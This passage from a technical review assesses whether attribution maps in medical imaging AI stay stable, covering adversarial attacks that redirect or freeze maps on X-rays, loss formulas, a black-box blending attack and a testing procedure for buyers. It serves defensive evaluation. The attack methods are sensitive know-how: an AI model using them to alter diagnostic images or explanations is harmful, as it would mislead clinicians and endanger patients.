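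Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that the overlap measure is too sensitive to tiny shifts. They compared another network's integrated-gradients maps before and after adding random noise to ImageNet photographs. The overlap was 26%, but it rose to 71% when they counted a top pixel as matched if the other map had one within three pixels of it horizontally and vertically.

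The looser measure may be too lenient. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two sets of 1000 pixels scattered at random would match by about 63%, though the figure would be lower for real maps because their top pixels tend to cluster. Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for photographs of flowers, and 70% of the answers agreed with the looser measure. But that total includes answers in which people thought the two maps differed and still found both relatable to the picture. This is harmless for a flower, but two different maps of an X-ray that both look plausible could mislead a clinician. The 30% figure therefore shows that noise reorders the top pixels, but not how often this would change a clinician's reading.

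### Driving the map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task. They wanted the altered image to produce a map of their choice while the network's whole output, and not just the label, stayed nearly the same. Their program started from the original image and adjusted it to reduce

$$L = \lVert h(x') - h_t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $h(x')$ its map, $h_t$ the target map and $f$ the network's output. The first term falls as the map approaches the target, and the second penalises any change in the output. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The alteration also had to be small enough to be hardly visible.

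The researchers tried this on six methods, using 100 photographs for each and VGG-16, a standard image network. The methods were gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and two variants of the gradient calculation called guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Each time, they picked two photographs at random, made a map of one and altered the other so that its map matched. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat.

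The altered maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. In one example, the map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated". Every photograph kept its label, and the typical change in the network's output was around 0.001, too small to notice in a printed percentage. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

These were everyday photographs, but Zhang and colleagues moved maps on chest X-rays in a similar way. Because the problem affects a wide range of methods, a buyer can't rule it out just by choosing another common one. The program needed hundreds of steps and full access to the network to find each change, so these results don't show that such changes arise by accident.

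### How far the map can move

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the shape of the set of images that share the same output. In the two-region model, the inputs with an output of 1.00 form two lines that meet in a corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to each line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner, although the output stays the same. In a network whose input has $d$ pixels, the corresponding set is a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, and the gradient map turns wherever the surface bends.

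Their theorem limits how far it can turn:

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

- $p$ and $p_0$ are the two images. They must give exactly the same output and lie close together on the surface.
- $h$ is the gradient map, scaled to length 1 so that only the relative importance of the pixels counts. Two such maps can differ by 2 at most.
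- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, which measures how sharply the surface bends at its most curved point nearby.
- $d_g$ is the distance between the images along the surface. It can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look the same may be far apart in this sense.
- $\beta$ sets how sharply the network's units bend. The theorem assumes softplus units, a rounded form of ReLU that becomes ReLU as $\beta$ grows without limit.
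- $C$ depends on the sizes of the weights in every layer, divided by the smallest length that the gradient has nearby. A network with large weights, or with a nearly flat score, has a larger $C$ and so a weaker guarantee.

In the rounded two-region model with $\beta = 100$, the largest curvature is about 71 and the distance along the curve is about 0.015, so the theorem limits the difference between the scaled maps to about 1.0. The actual difference is 0.84. With $\beta = 1$, the limit is about 0.01 and the map hardly changes. With $\beta = 1000$, the limit exceeds 10, which is uninformative because two scaled maps can never differ by more than 2. An ordinary ReLU network has perfectly sharp kinks, so the theorem gives no limit when two images lie on opposite sides of one.

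A weak guarantee does not prove that the map will move, since the two images may lie on a flat part of the surface. The theorem also covers only gradient maps, although the experiments suggest that something similar holds for the other methods. It is useful in practice because it shows that less curvature means a steadier map, which is the reasoning behind smoothing as a remedy.

### Is the map at fault, or the model?

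Ghorbani and colleagues raise the objection that the fragile part is the network rather than the map. Each gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, so if the two maps disagree, it is because the network behaves differently at the two images.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. They argue that when a model is fragile, making its explanations steadier can make them less faithful. Subhash and colleagues likewise describe an inevitable trade-off, in which a faithful explanation of an overly sensitive model will also be unstable.

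Both gradient maps can be correct in the two-region model, but it is hard to call that model fragile, because its output never changes by more than the largest change in either input. Only its slope is unstable, and the slope matters to the clinician only because someone chose to display it. Shapley values hardly moved for the same model and the same two inputs, so the choice of attribution method is partly responsible for the change in the map.

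If fragile predictions were the whole problem, training networks to resist small changes should also steady the maps, but the evidence is mixed. Kamath and colleagues found that this training steadied the maps on smaller image collections but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones. On ImageNet with random noise, the effect depended on the method used to explain the network. After the training, the top-pixel overlap fell from 26% to 19% for integrated gradients but rose from 29% to 56% for DeepLIFT. Kamath and colleagues also identify a fault in the maps themselves, which can concentrate on one small region even when the image has several important parts, as the gradient map does for the patient with two dense regions.

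In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate instability caused by the attribution method from instability caused by the network. They argue that a fair test of a method compares maps only between similar images, and that images should count as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores. To find such images, they trained a separate image generator for each original to produce close variants. They then compared several methods on pairs of networks, one well trained and one poorly trained. The chest X-ray pair had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. An older measure of stability ranked guided backpropagation third on the better X-ray network and last on the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both, which they take as a sign that it reflects the method and not the network.

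The idea is sound, but the test is looser than it seems. In their example images, the raw score could differ by up to 5, which can turn a probability of 50% into 99% in a network with one output per finding. The measure also uses the plain distance between two sets of scores, so a method that outputs smaller numbers can look steadier on any network. Requiring similar outputs does not remove the problem either, because the two inputs to the two-region model produce identical outputs but opposite maps.

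Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least faithful, while integrated gradients were less stable and more faithful. This looks like the trade-off that Tan and Tian describe. Sarpong and Commey describe it more precisely, as a conflict between describing the network at one exact image and describing its average behaviour over similar images. The objection that both maps are correct therefore holds only for someone who wants to know about one exact arrangement of pixels. A clinician has no reason to care about that, because two X-rays of the same patient taken a second apart would differ by more than the changes in these experiments.

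### Reading the map as a reason

A clinician is likely to read a coloured patch as the reason the model diagnosed a collapsed lung. Ghorbani and colleagues note that users often read maps this way, and Sarpong and Commey warn that standard attribution methods do not support a causal reading without strong further assumptions. In the two-region model, that reading is false. When the regions have values of 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient map marks only the first, but the output would still have been 0.99 if that region had been completely clear, with a value of 0.

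Suppose the radiologist knows that the marked region is dense because of an old scar. If they took the map as the model's reason, they would reject the finding and miss the collapse in the other region. The map shows only that a slight change in the marked region would alter the score, while a slight change in the unmarked region would not. The radiologist cannot use it to rule out disease in the unmarked region, or to conclude that the diagnosis is wrong if the marked region is harmless.

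A clinician can't tell from a confident score whether the map is stable. The two-region model gives its highest possible output, 1.00, right next to the point where its map flips. The risk is probably greatest for patients with two areas of disease that look about equally severe, such as pneumonia in both lungs, because a trivial difference between two images can then determine which area the map marks.

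## Testing whether the map moves

To test whether a system's maps are stable, a tester has to alter some images slightly, run the system again and compare the maps. The tester can search for the most damaging small change, which shows what an attacker could achieve, or apply the compression and noise that images pick up in ordinary use. An assessment needs both, because some methods produce maps that are stable under compression but not under attack.

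### The procedure

1. Choose at least 100 random images that the developers did not use for training. Add a separate group of patients with two similar areas of disease, whose maps are probably the likeliest to jump.
2. Fix the perturbation budget, and state how much the tester knows about the model.
3. Run the system twice on each unaltered image and compare the two maps. Then compare maps from different patients.
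4. Search for the change within the budget that moves the map most while the diagnosis stays the same. Save the altered image in the format the hospital uses, and run the complete system on the saved file.
5. Set aside every image whose label changed, or whose probability moved by more than a small margin such as one percentage point, and report how many there were.
6. Score how far each remaining map moved, with at least two measures, and note whether its brightest area is now in a different part of the anatomy.
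7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with random noise of the same size, and then with ordinary degradation.

The search is slow, which limits how many images a test can include. For this reason, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, attacked 100 random images for each attribution method. Even if none of 100 random maps moves badly, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The patients with two areas of disease need a separate result, because including them with the random images would make failures look more common than they are in the clinic.

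Repetto and colleagues set the budget at 2 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, a change too small to see in a single pixel. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanation methods in medical imaging, describes tests that allow up to 5% of the brightness range, or nearly 13 levels. A larger budget moves the maps further, so two vendors' results are comparable only at the same budget, and a tester learns more from several budgets than from one. The number of levels also depends on the image's scale. Hospital X-rays often have 4,096 levels of grey, so 2 parts in 255 is about 32 levels.

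With full access to the model, the tester can calculate which way to push each pixel. Few attackers would have that access, but it is useful in a test because a search with less information may fail simply for being a poor search, and the hospital would learn little from that failure. Vendors seldom hand over their models, so the manufacturer or an independent laboratory usually has to run this part. Even a search with full access may find a change that moves the map a long way without finding the worst one, so the tester should start it from several points and give it more than one aim, such as dimming the original bright area and drawing the map to a chosen place.

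The saved file matters because the search works with fractions of a grey level, and saving rounds them to whole levels, which can undo part of the change.

Step 5 is stricter than most published tests. Repetto and colleagues required only that the label stay the same. Other researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. If an alteration halved every patient's probability, clinicians would see quite different numbers but the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, so the probability needs to be checked for each image.

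The comparisons in step 3 provide baselines for interpreting the similarity scores. Some methods, such as SmoothGrad, use random numbers, so two maps of the same unaltered image differ a little. Maps of different patients can get fairly high similarity scores because all of them are dark at the edges. A similarity of 0.6 after an attack is alarming if two runs on the same unaltered image give 0.95, but if those runs also give 0.6, the score is no evidence that the attack changed the map.

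### Drawing the map into a corner

The most direct medical evidence comes from the group whose corner-marking X-rays opened this report. They first reported the attack in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2021), then presented a conference version, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022). The 2024 article adds a test with radiologists and further experiments.

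Zhang and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings: atelectasis, an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), oedema, and fluid around the lungs. Nearly all of the study's 191,229 X-rays went into training and tuning the networks, and the test set had only 202.

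For each finding, a program altered the X-ray to make the map show a square in the top right corner without changing the prediction. The group repeated this for seven attribution methods. Two of these have not come up earlier in this report: Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer pixel map, and XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image. The AUC was 0.88 both before and after the alterations, for both networks and every method, but the maps changed a great deal. Where a cell in this table has two figures, there is one for each network.

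| Method | SSIM with the original map | SSIM with the corner square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Gradient × image | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.74, 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.82, 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.47, 0.48 | 0.85, 0.83 |

Averaged over the two networks, the similarity to the square was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the other six. Grad-CAM's maps also had the lowest similarity to the originals, so they had moved at least as far as the others, and the lower score does not show that Grad-CAM resisted the attack better. Its maps did not form a neat square, perhaps because Grad-CAM builds them from a coarse grid, but they would be no more useful to a clinician than if they had.

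The high figures in the last column may overstate the attack's effect. The target map is dark except for one square, so any mostly dark map will resemble it to some extent. The main results do not give the similarity between the target and the *original* maps, which would show how much of the 0.82 is due to the attack. The example images are more convincing, since the bright area shifts towards the corner for every method.

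The attack also worked on a ResNet-50 network that classified brain tumours, using a collection of 7,022 MRI images. Zhang and colleagues report similar conclusions there, so the weakness is not limited to chest X-rays.

### The same map with the opposite diagnosis

The group also ran the reverse experiment, in which the program had to flip each prediction, from "present" to "absent" or vice versa, and keep the map unchanged. The AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, which means that the networks now ranked almost every healthy patient above almost every sick one. The maps still had an SSIM of 0.76 to 0.88 with the originals.

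These changes alter the prediction, so ordinary accuracy monitoring could catch them if they were widespread. A hospital that relies on the map to expose a corrupted diagnosis should also run the mirror test.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the mirror experiment on a research prototype from a commercial vendor. They could not see inside it, so they used three networks of their own to create the altered images and tested them on the prototype, hoping it had similar weaknesses. For the four findings the systems shared, the prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM of its maps stayed above 0.88.

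This shows that an outsider can damage a vendor's predictions without access to the model. It is weaker evidence about the maps, because a fall of 8.6% suggests that most predictions changed much less than in the group's own networks, and a map should stay much the same when the prediction does. The published examples do show large changes in probability beside nearly unchanged maps, but there are only four of them. The main article also reports no attempt to change the prototype's map while keeping its diagnosis the same, although a buyer of such a product would most want to know about that kind of failure.

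### A correlation that is low either way

Zhang and colleagues summarise both experiments with a new measure, the prediction-saliency correlation, or PSC. For each X-ray, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the prediction changed, $a_i$, and how much the map changed, $b_i$. The PSC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two over all the X-rays:

$$\text{PSC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

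A prediction–saliency correlation (PSC) of 1 means the map changes most where the prediction changes most, and 0 means no relation. In *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023) treat values above 0.5 as high. They report a maximum of 0.25 in the mirror experiment and 0.12 in the corner experiment, and conclude that all seven methods are weak. They recommend using the score to validate attribution methods before anyone relies on them.

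In the corner experiment, the conclusion does not follow from the score. The program held every prediction nearly constant, so the $a_i$ are all tiny and differ only by the small changes the search left in the predictions. That leaves almost no variation for the map changes to correlate with. An invented example with four X-rays shows the problem.

| X-ray | Change in prediction | Change in map A | Change in map B | Change in map C |
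|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **PSC** | | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Method A is excellent because its map hardly moves, and Method B is terrible because its map is unstable, yet both get a PSC of 0. Method C is as unstable as B but gets a perfect score, because a correlation measures only whether the changes rise and fall together, not how large they are.

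The mirror experiment has a milder version of the same fault. The program flipped every prediction, so the $a_i$ are all large and fall in a narrow range, which tends to lower the correlation regardless of how the maps change.

The SSIM figures alone show that the instability is real. If anything, the PSC understates the problem. Pooling the two experiments would give one group of X-rays with large changes in prediction and small changes in the map, and another with the reverse. The correlation would then probably be negative, which is much worse for the methods than 0.12. A tester who uses the PSC should calculate it over alterations that change the predictions by widely varying amounts, and should always report the size of the map changes with it.

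### Could the radiologists see the alterations?

The attack is only dangerous if people do not notice the altered image. Two radiologists from the research group looked at 270 pairs of X-rays, 120 from the mirror experiment and 150 from the corner experiment. Each pair showed an original and its altered copy in random order. The radiologists had first practised on another 150 pairs with the altered image labelled. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging picked the altered image in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years of postdoctoral experience did so in 63 (23.3%).

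Someone who guessed would get about 135 right, or 50%. The experienced reader's 121 is a little low but compatible with guessing, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The junior reader's 63 is almost nine standard deviations below 135, which is too far to be explained by guessing.

The interpretation of the junior reader's score therefore depends on which answers were allowed. The article says that readers had to identify the altered image in each pair, and mentions no option such as "cannot tell". If there was such an option and it counted as wrong, the score makes sense, since a reader who declined 144 pairs and guessed the other 126 would get about 63 right. If there wasn't, the junior reader could apparently tell the images apart but usually chose the wrong one. That would mean that the alterations were visible, which is the opposite of what Zhang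 and colleagues conclude. A mistake in recording the order of the images could also produce the score.

Neither reader did better than guessing, so the gap between them doesn't support the group's suggestion that it may reflect experience. The group offers to share the detailed answers on request, which could settle the matter. Until someone checks them, the experienced reader's result is reasonable evidence that the alterations are hard to see, but the junior reader's result is best left out of the argument. Showing the two images side by side at least made the alterations easier to spot than they would be in practice, where a clinician would have only the altered image. A repeat of the test should force a choice for every pair and record the reader's confidence separately.

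### Eight networks and ten methods

Repetto and colleagues tested far more combinations. They used photographs of skin lesions, X-rays of children's chests and retinal scans, all 224 by 224 pixels and from MedMNIST, a public set of medical images in a standard format. They tested four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and weighs how they relate to one another. Each network classified between 91% and 95% of test images correctly. The group paired the convolutional networks with eight attribution methods and the transformers with two, AttnLRP and LibraGrad.

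Their worst-case test was a top-k attack like that of Ghorbani and colleagues, with a budget of 2 and 100 steps. They scored the movement in three ways. One was SSIM. Another was the plain distance between the maps, written $\ell_2$, which adds up the squared differences of all the pixels and takes the square root. The third was their own measure, the convolution density agreement $\rho$, which should forgive tiny shifts. It blurs each map by averaging every pixel with its eight neighbours, rescales the map so that its values add up to 1, and compares the results:

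$$\rho = 1 - \text{JSD}(D_a, D_b).$$

Here $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the blurred, rescaled maps and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 means identical maps.

The choice of measure changes the ranking completely. These are the results for one network, DenseNet-121, on the children's chest X-rays.

| Method | $\rho$ (higher is steadier) | SSIM (higher is steadier) | $\ell_2$ (lower is steadier) |
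|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.75 | 0.32 | 16.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.74 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 15.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.66 | 0.42 | 76.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.44 | 12.9 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.37 | 14.5 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.49 | 0.33 | 74.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.33 | 73.4 |

The plain gradient ranks first by $\rho$ and last by SSIM. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, ranks fourth by $\rho$, third by SSIM and last by distance. A vendor could truthfully report any of these figures, and a buyer who saw only one wouldn't know how the method ranked on the other measures.

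Some of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves. Grad-CAM and its relatives produce broad blobs, so when a blob moves, thousands of pixels change and the distance is large. The gradient produces fine speckle, which the blurring in $\rho$ smooths into a nearly even grey. By the formula, two unrelated maps of random speckle would score roughly 0.9, so the gradient's first place may reflect speckle more than stability. Repetto and colleagues interpret the same figures more favourably, as a sign that the overall structure of gradient maps often survives. Comparing maps from different patients, as in step 3, would show which interpretation is right. $\rho$ is also of limited use to clinicians because it tolerates a shift of only a pixel or two, so it can't distinguish a bright area that has moved to the next rib from one that has moved to the other lung.

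SmoothGrad did best overall, and Repetto and colleagues call it the most robust method for convolutional networks. For the ResNet-50 network on skin lesions, its SSIM was 0.62 after the attack and after a reduction in contrast, and 0.61 after JPEG compression and after speckle noise. Such different alterations should not change the maps by almost the same amount. The most likely explanation is that SmoothGrad's own random noise makes two runs differ by about that much, even on the same image. If so, the alterations added almost nothing, and the method is steadier than 0.62 suggests, but a clinician who ran it twice on the same image would still see two different maps. A second run on the unaltered images would also have settled whether this explanation is right.

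The search may also have been too weak against some networks. Three of the four convolutional networks use ReLU units, and a search against their gradient maps needs a smoothed copy of the network, which Repetto and colleagues do not describe using. The gradient maps' $\rho$ was 0.51 to 0.76 on these three networks and lower, at 0.44 to 0.49, on the fourth, ConvNeXt, which uses smooth units. Their SSIM was low on all four, so the evidence is mixed, but gradient maps on ReLU networks could well be less stable than the table suggests.

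On the retinal scans, AttnLRP's maps barely moved, with an SSIM of 0.96 or more for all four transformers. On the chest X-rays, its SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 depending on the transformer, and LibraGrad's ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* lists among the methods most vulnerable to noise, with maps that changed by more than 40%. A method's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with the network and images the hospital will use.

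### Compression, speckle and contrast

Repetto and colleagues could test ordinary degradation on every test image because it required no search. They used software that imitates common faults in medical images to lower the contrast, apply JPEG compression or add speckle, a grainy noise.

Lowering the contrast of skin lesion images barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which fell from 91% to 90%. How much the maps changed depended almost entirely on the attribution method. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after was 0.95 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for Grad-CAM, but only 0.36 for the plain gradient and 0.33 for gradient × input. A hospital using either gradient method could change its scanner's contrast setting, see little change in accuracy, and get different maps for nearly every patient.

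JPEG compression and speckle were harsher, and lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy on skin lesions from above 90% to between 72% and 83%. Many diagnoses changed, and a map should change when the diagnosis does, so these results provide little evidence about how maps respond to changes that preserve the prediction. The drop in accuracy also suggests that the compression was heavier than a hospital would tolerate, so a tester should use the hospital's real settings instead.

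The VGG-16 network on chest X-rays is the clearest exception. Its accuracy was 95% on the original images and 96% after compression. Similar accuracy can hide changed diagnoses that cancel out, but here no more than about 9% can have changed. The only possible labels were pneumonia and normal, so every changed diagnosis was wrong either before compression (5% of images) or after it (4%). The maps nevertheless changed a lot for every method except SmoothGrad, whose average SSIM stayed above 0.9. The average was 0.35 for the gradient, 0.44 for integrated gradients and 0.64 for Grad-CAM, which is too low to be explained by changed diagnoses in fewer than a tenth of the images.

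These results also show why a system that passes one test still needs the other. On ResNet-50 and skin lesions, Grad-CAM++ kept an SSIM of 0.95 under lower contrast and 0.78 under compression, but only 0.53 under attack. The contrast and compression scores are more relevant for a hospital that signs its images at the scanner.

The rankings here also depend on the measure. When Repetto and colleagues compressed the skin images, LibraGrad was steadier than AttnLRP on all four transformers by $\rho$ but less steady on all four by SSIM.

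### Testing without access to the model

A hospital can usually only submit images to a product and see its results. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only that access and takes a single step instead of hundreds.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and ranks "cat" second. The attacker picks a photograph that the network labels "cat" with great confidence, asks for its attribution map, and notes which pixels matter most. The attacker then blends those pixels faintly into the dog photograph. With $x$ for the original pixel value, $\bar{x}$ for the value in the cat photograph and $\alpha$ for the strength of the blend, the new value is

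$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}.$$

Pixels outside the selected group stay unchanged. The aim is to add traces of the class that the network already confuses most.

Pesce and colleagues tried this on ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They used three attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences divided by the total of the original map, so two maps with equal totals and no overlap would score 200%. For comparison, they also added random noise to the same photographs.

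A 3% blend of the top tenth of the pixels changed the transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 72%, compared with 32% for noise, while the probability of the predicted class changed by about one percentage point. On ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps by 38% and noise changed them by 35%, so choosing the pixels carefully added almost nothing. When Pesce and colleagues blended in only the top hundredth, noise changed the maps more than the attack did. Stronger blends changed the maps more on both networks, but they also changed the probability, by more than 10 points at the highest settings.

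This attack allows larger pixel changes than the worst-case tests above. A 3% blend can change a pixel by almost 8 levels out of 255, and a 15% blend by 38. Pesce and colleagues have not tried it on medical images. It would need adapting for chest X-rays, where several findings can be present at once and there may be no single runner-up, and they leave that for future work.

The method is useful to a buyer mainly as an easy first check. If a faint blend moves a product's maps to the wrong place, the buyer has found a fault without the vendor's help, but if the maps don't move, the buyer knows only that one rather crude attack failed. The same is true of images built against a substitute network, the approach Zhang and colleagues took with the commercial prototype.

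### SHAP scores for clinical tables

There is much less evidence on tables of clinical values. Karikari tested attacks on a random forest for diabetes, which averages many decision trees, and on logistic regression models for heart disease and stroke. The attacks altered patients' values within clinically plausible limits. They worked by changing the values that could plausibly change most, not those that mattered most to the model overall. In the diabetes model, they also changed which value SHAP ranked first.

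However, these attacks changed the prediction, so the SHAP scores had to change too, because they account for the prediction's distance from the average. A clinician would receive a wrong result with a wrong explanation, which is harmful but differs from a sound result with a misleading explanation. Karikari also tried to steer the explanations deliberately after retraining the models to resist attack, and found it very difficult. The limits on plausible values seem to leave an attacker little room to alter the inputs.

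The arithmetic of the simplest models points the same way. In logistic regression, if the software calculates SHAP on the log-odds scale and treats the values as independent, each score is a fixed weight times the distance of the patient's value from the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i).$$

A small change in blood pressure can therefore cause only a small change in the score for blood pressure, and none in the score for cholesterol. A gradient map, by contrast, can jump. To keep the prediction constant, an attacker has to raise one score by as much as the others fall. A random forest's scores can shift abruptly, because its trees split patients at thresholds and a tiny change can carry a value across several of them.

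The order of the scores can change even without a jump. If lactate contributes 15.5 points to a patient's risk of sepsis and blood pressure contributes 14.5, moving one point from lactate to blood pressure puts blood pressure first, although the total stays at 30. A clinician who reads only the first line would then get a different explanation.

The procedure for images also works for tables, with a few changes. The limit on changes to each value should be its normal measurement error, which differs between a lactate test and a blood pressure cuff, and values such as age should stay fixed. The tester then searches for combinations of changes within those limits that leave the predicted risk the same, and records how often the top-ranked value changes and by how many points the scores move. A table has perhaps 20 values, while an image has 50,000 pixels, so the search takes much less computation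 and the tester can run it for every patient in the test set.

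## Checking that a stable map reflects the model

A map that always marked the same part of the chest would pass any stability test and could even look accurate. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the areas that experts had marked as pneumothorax on earlier X-rays and used the average as the map for every new patient. They did the same for pneumonia. For both diseases, the fixed map located the disease at least as well as seven of the eight attribution methods they tested.

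A tester must therefore also check whether the map depends on what the network has learned, whether the output depends on the marked areas, and whether those areas contain disease. Developers seldom run these checks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found only four that measured the quality of their maps. The rest mostly inspected the maps by eye or compared them with known anatomy, and some reported no check.

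### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a tester replaces them with random numbers and the map barely changes, the map can't have been showing what the network learned.

Arun and colleagues started at the output end of a trained network and randomised one block of layers after another until no trained weights remained. They used SSIM to compare the final map with the original. The pass mark was the average similarity between maps of different patients, taken from 50 random pairs. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map more than switching to another patient did.

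Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed for both diseases, while integrated gradients and XRAI failed for both. Integrated gradients may have failed because of its formula. Random weights change the gradients, but the method still multiplies them by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. The outline of the ribs can therefore appear in the map even when the network's weights are random. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions, whose borders come from the image, so it probably failed for a similar reason.

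A pass proves much less than a failure, because it shows that the map depends on the weights but not that it describes them correctly. The networks that Heo and colleagues tuned to give false maps would presumably pass, since the tuning stored the false map in the weights and randomising the weights would destroy it. The pass mark can also be too lenient. If a method gives nearly the same map for every patient, with an average SSIM of 0.95 between patients, a similarity of 0.90 after randomising counts as a pass although the map has hardly changed. A tester should report both figures.

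### Removing the marked regions

In a deletion test, software removes parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a large area is better. Both tests compare the result with that of removing or restoring parts in random order.

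But software has to replace whatever it removes from an image, and the choice of replacement affects the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four options on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. Two of them, black patches and white patches, were far outside the range of brightness in the real scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth, attention masking, made the transformer leave the patches out of its calculation. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the transformer's weighting of the patches.

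| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, removing them at random lowered the model's confidence about as fast as removing them in the order given by any of the maps. Black patches are so extreme that they probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so the fall in confidence reveals little about the tissue underneath. A tester who used only black patches would have concluded that HiResCAM was no better than chance, but it clearly outperformed random removal when patches were removed by attention masking.

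The comparison between methods can also be unfair. Grad-CAM explains one particular answer, such as "malignant", whereas plain attention rollout gives the same map for every answer. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three answers, using a slightly different calculation, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than plain rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from having a specific answer to explain. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking might differ for a more accurate network.

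Deletion and insertion tests can also give conflicting results. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that they did so on both everyday and medical images. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues found that on one transformer Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of 11 methods, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was about twice that of a variant of integrated gradients (0.138 against 0.068). Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, which restore the important area quickly but also include a lot that is irrelevant.

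The deletion test has a more basic weakness, as the two-region model shows. When the regions have values of 1.00 and 0.99, removing the first lowers the output to 0.99, and removing the second leaves it at 1.00. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed. The two opposite gradient maps therefore get almost the same deletion score, which doesn't show that each map omits half the disease. A tester could detect the omission by removing the regions separately and then together.

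### Comparing the map with expert markings

Arun and colleagues scored each map on how well its pixel values separated diseased pixels from healthy ones. The score combines precision (the share of marked pixels that are diseased) and recall (the share of diseased pixels that are marked) across all possible cut-offs. A perfect map scores 1. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, and the fixed average picture scored 0.14. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.16 and 0.52, and the fixed picture scored 0.47. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease scored higher than every map, at 0.40 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia.

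The group also trained networks more than once to see whether the maps agreed. The table gives the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. In the last two columns, a pass means an average SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Beats the fixed picture | Changes with random weights | Agrees after retraining | Agrees with another network design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
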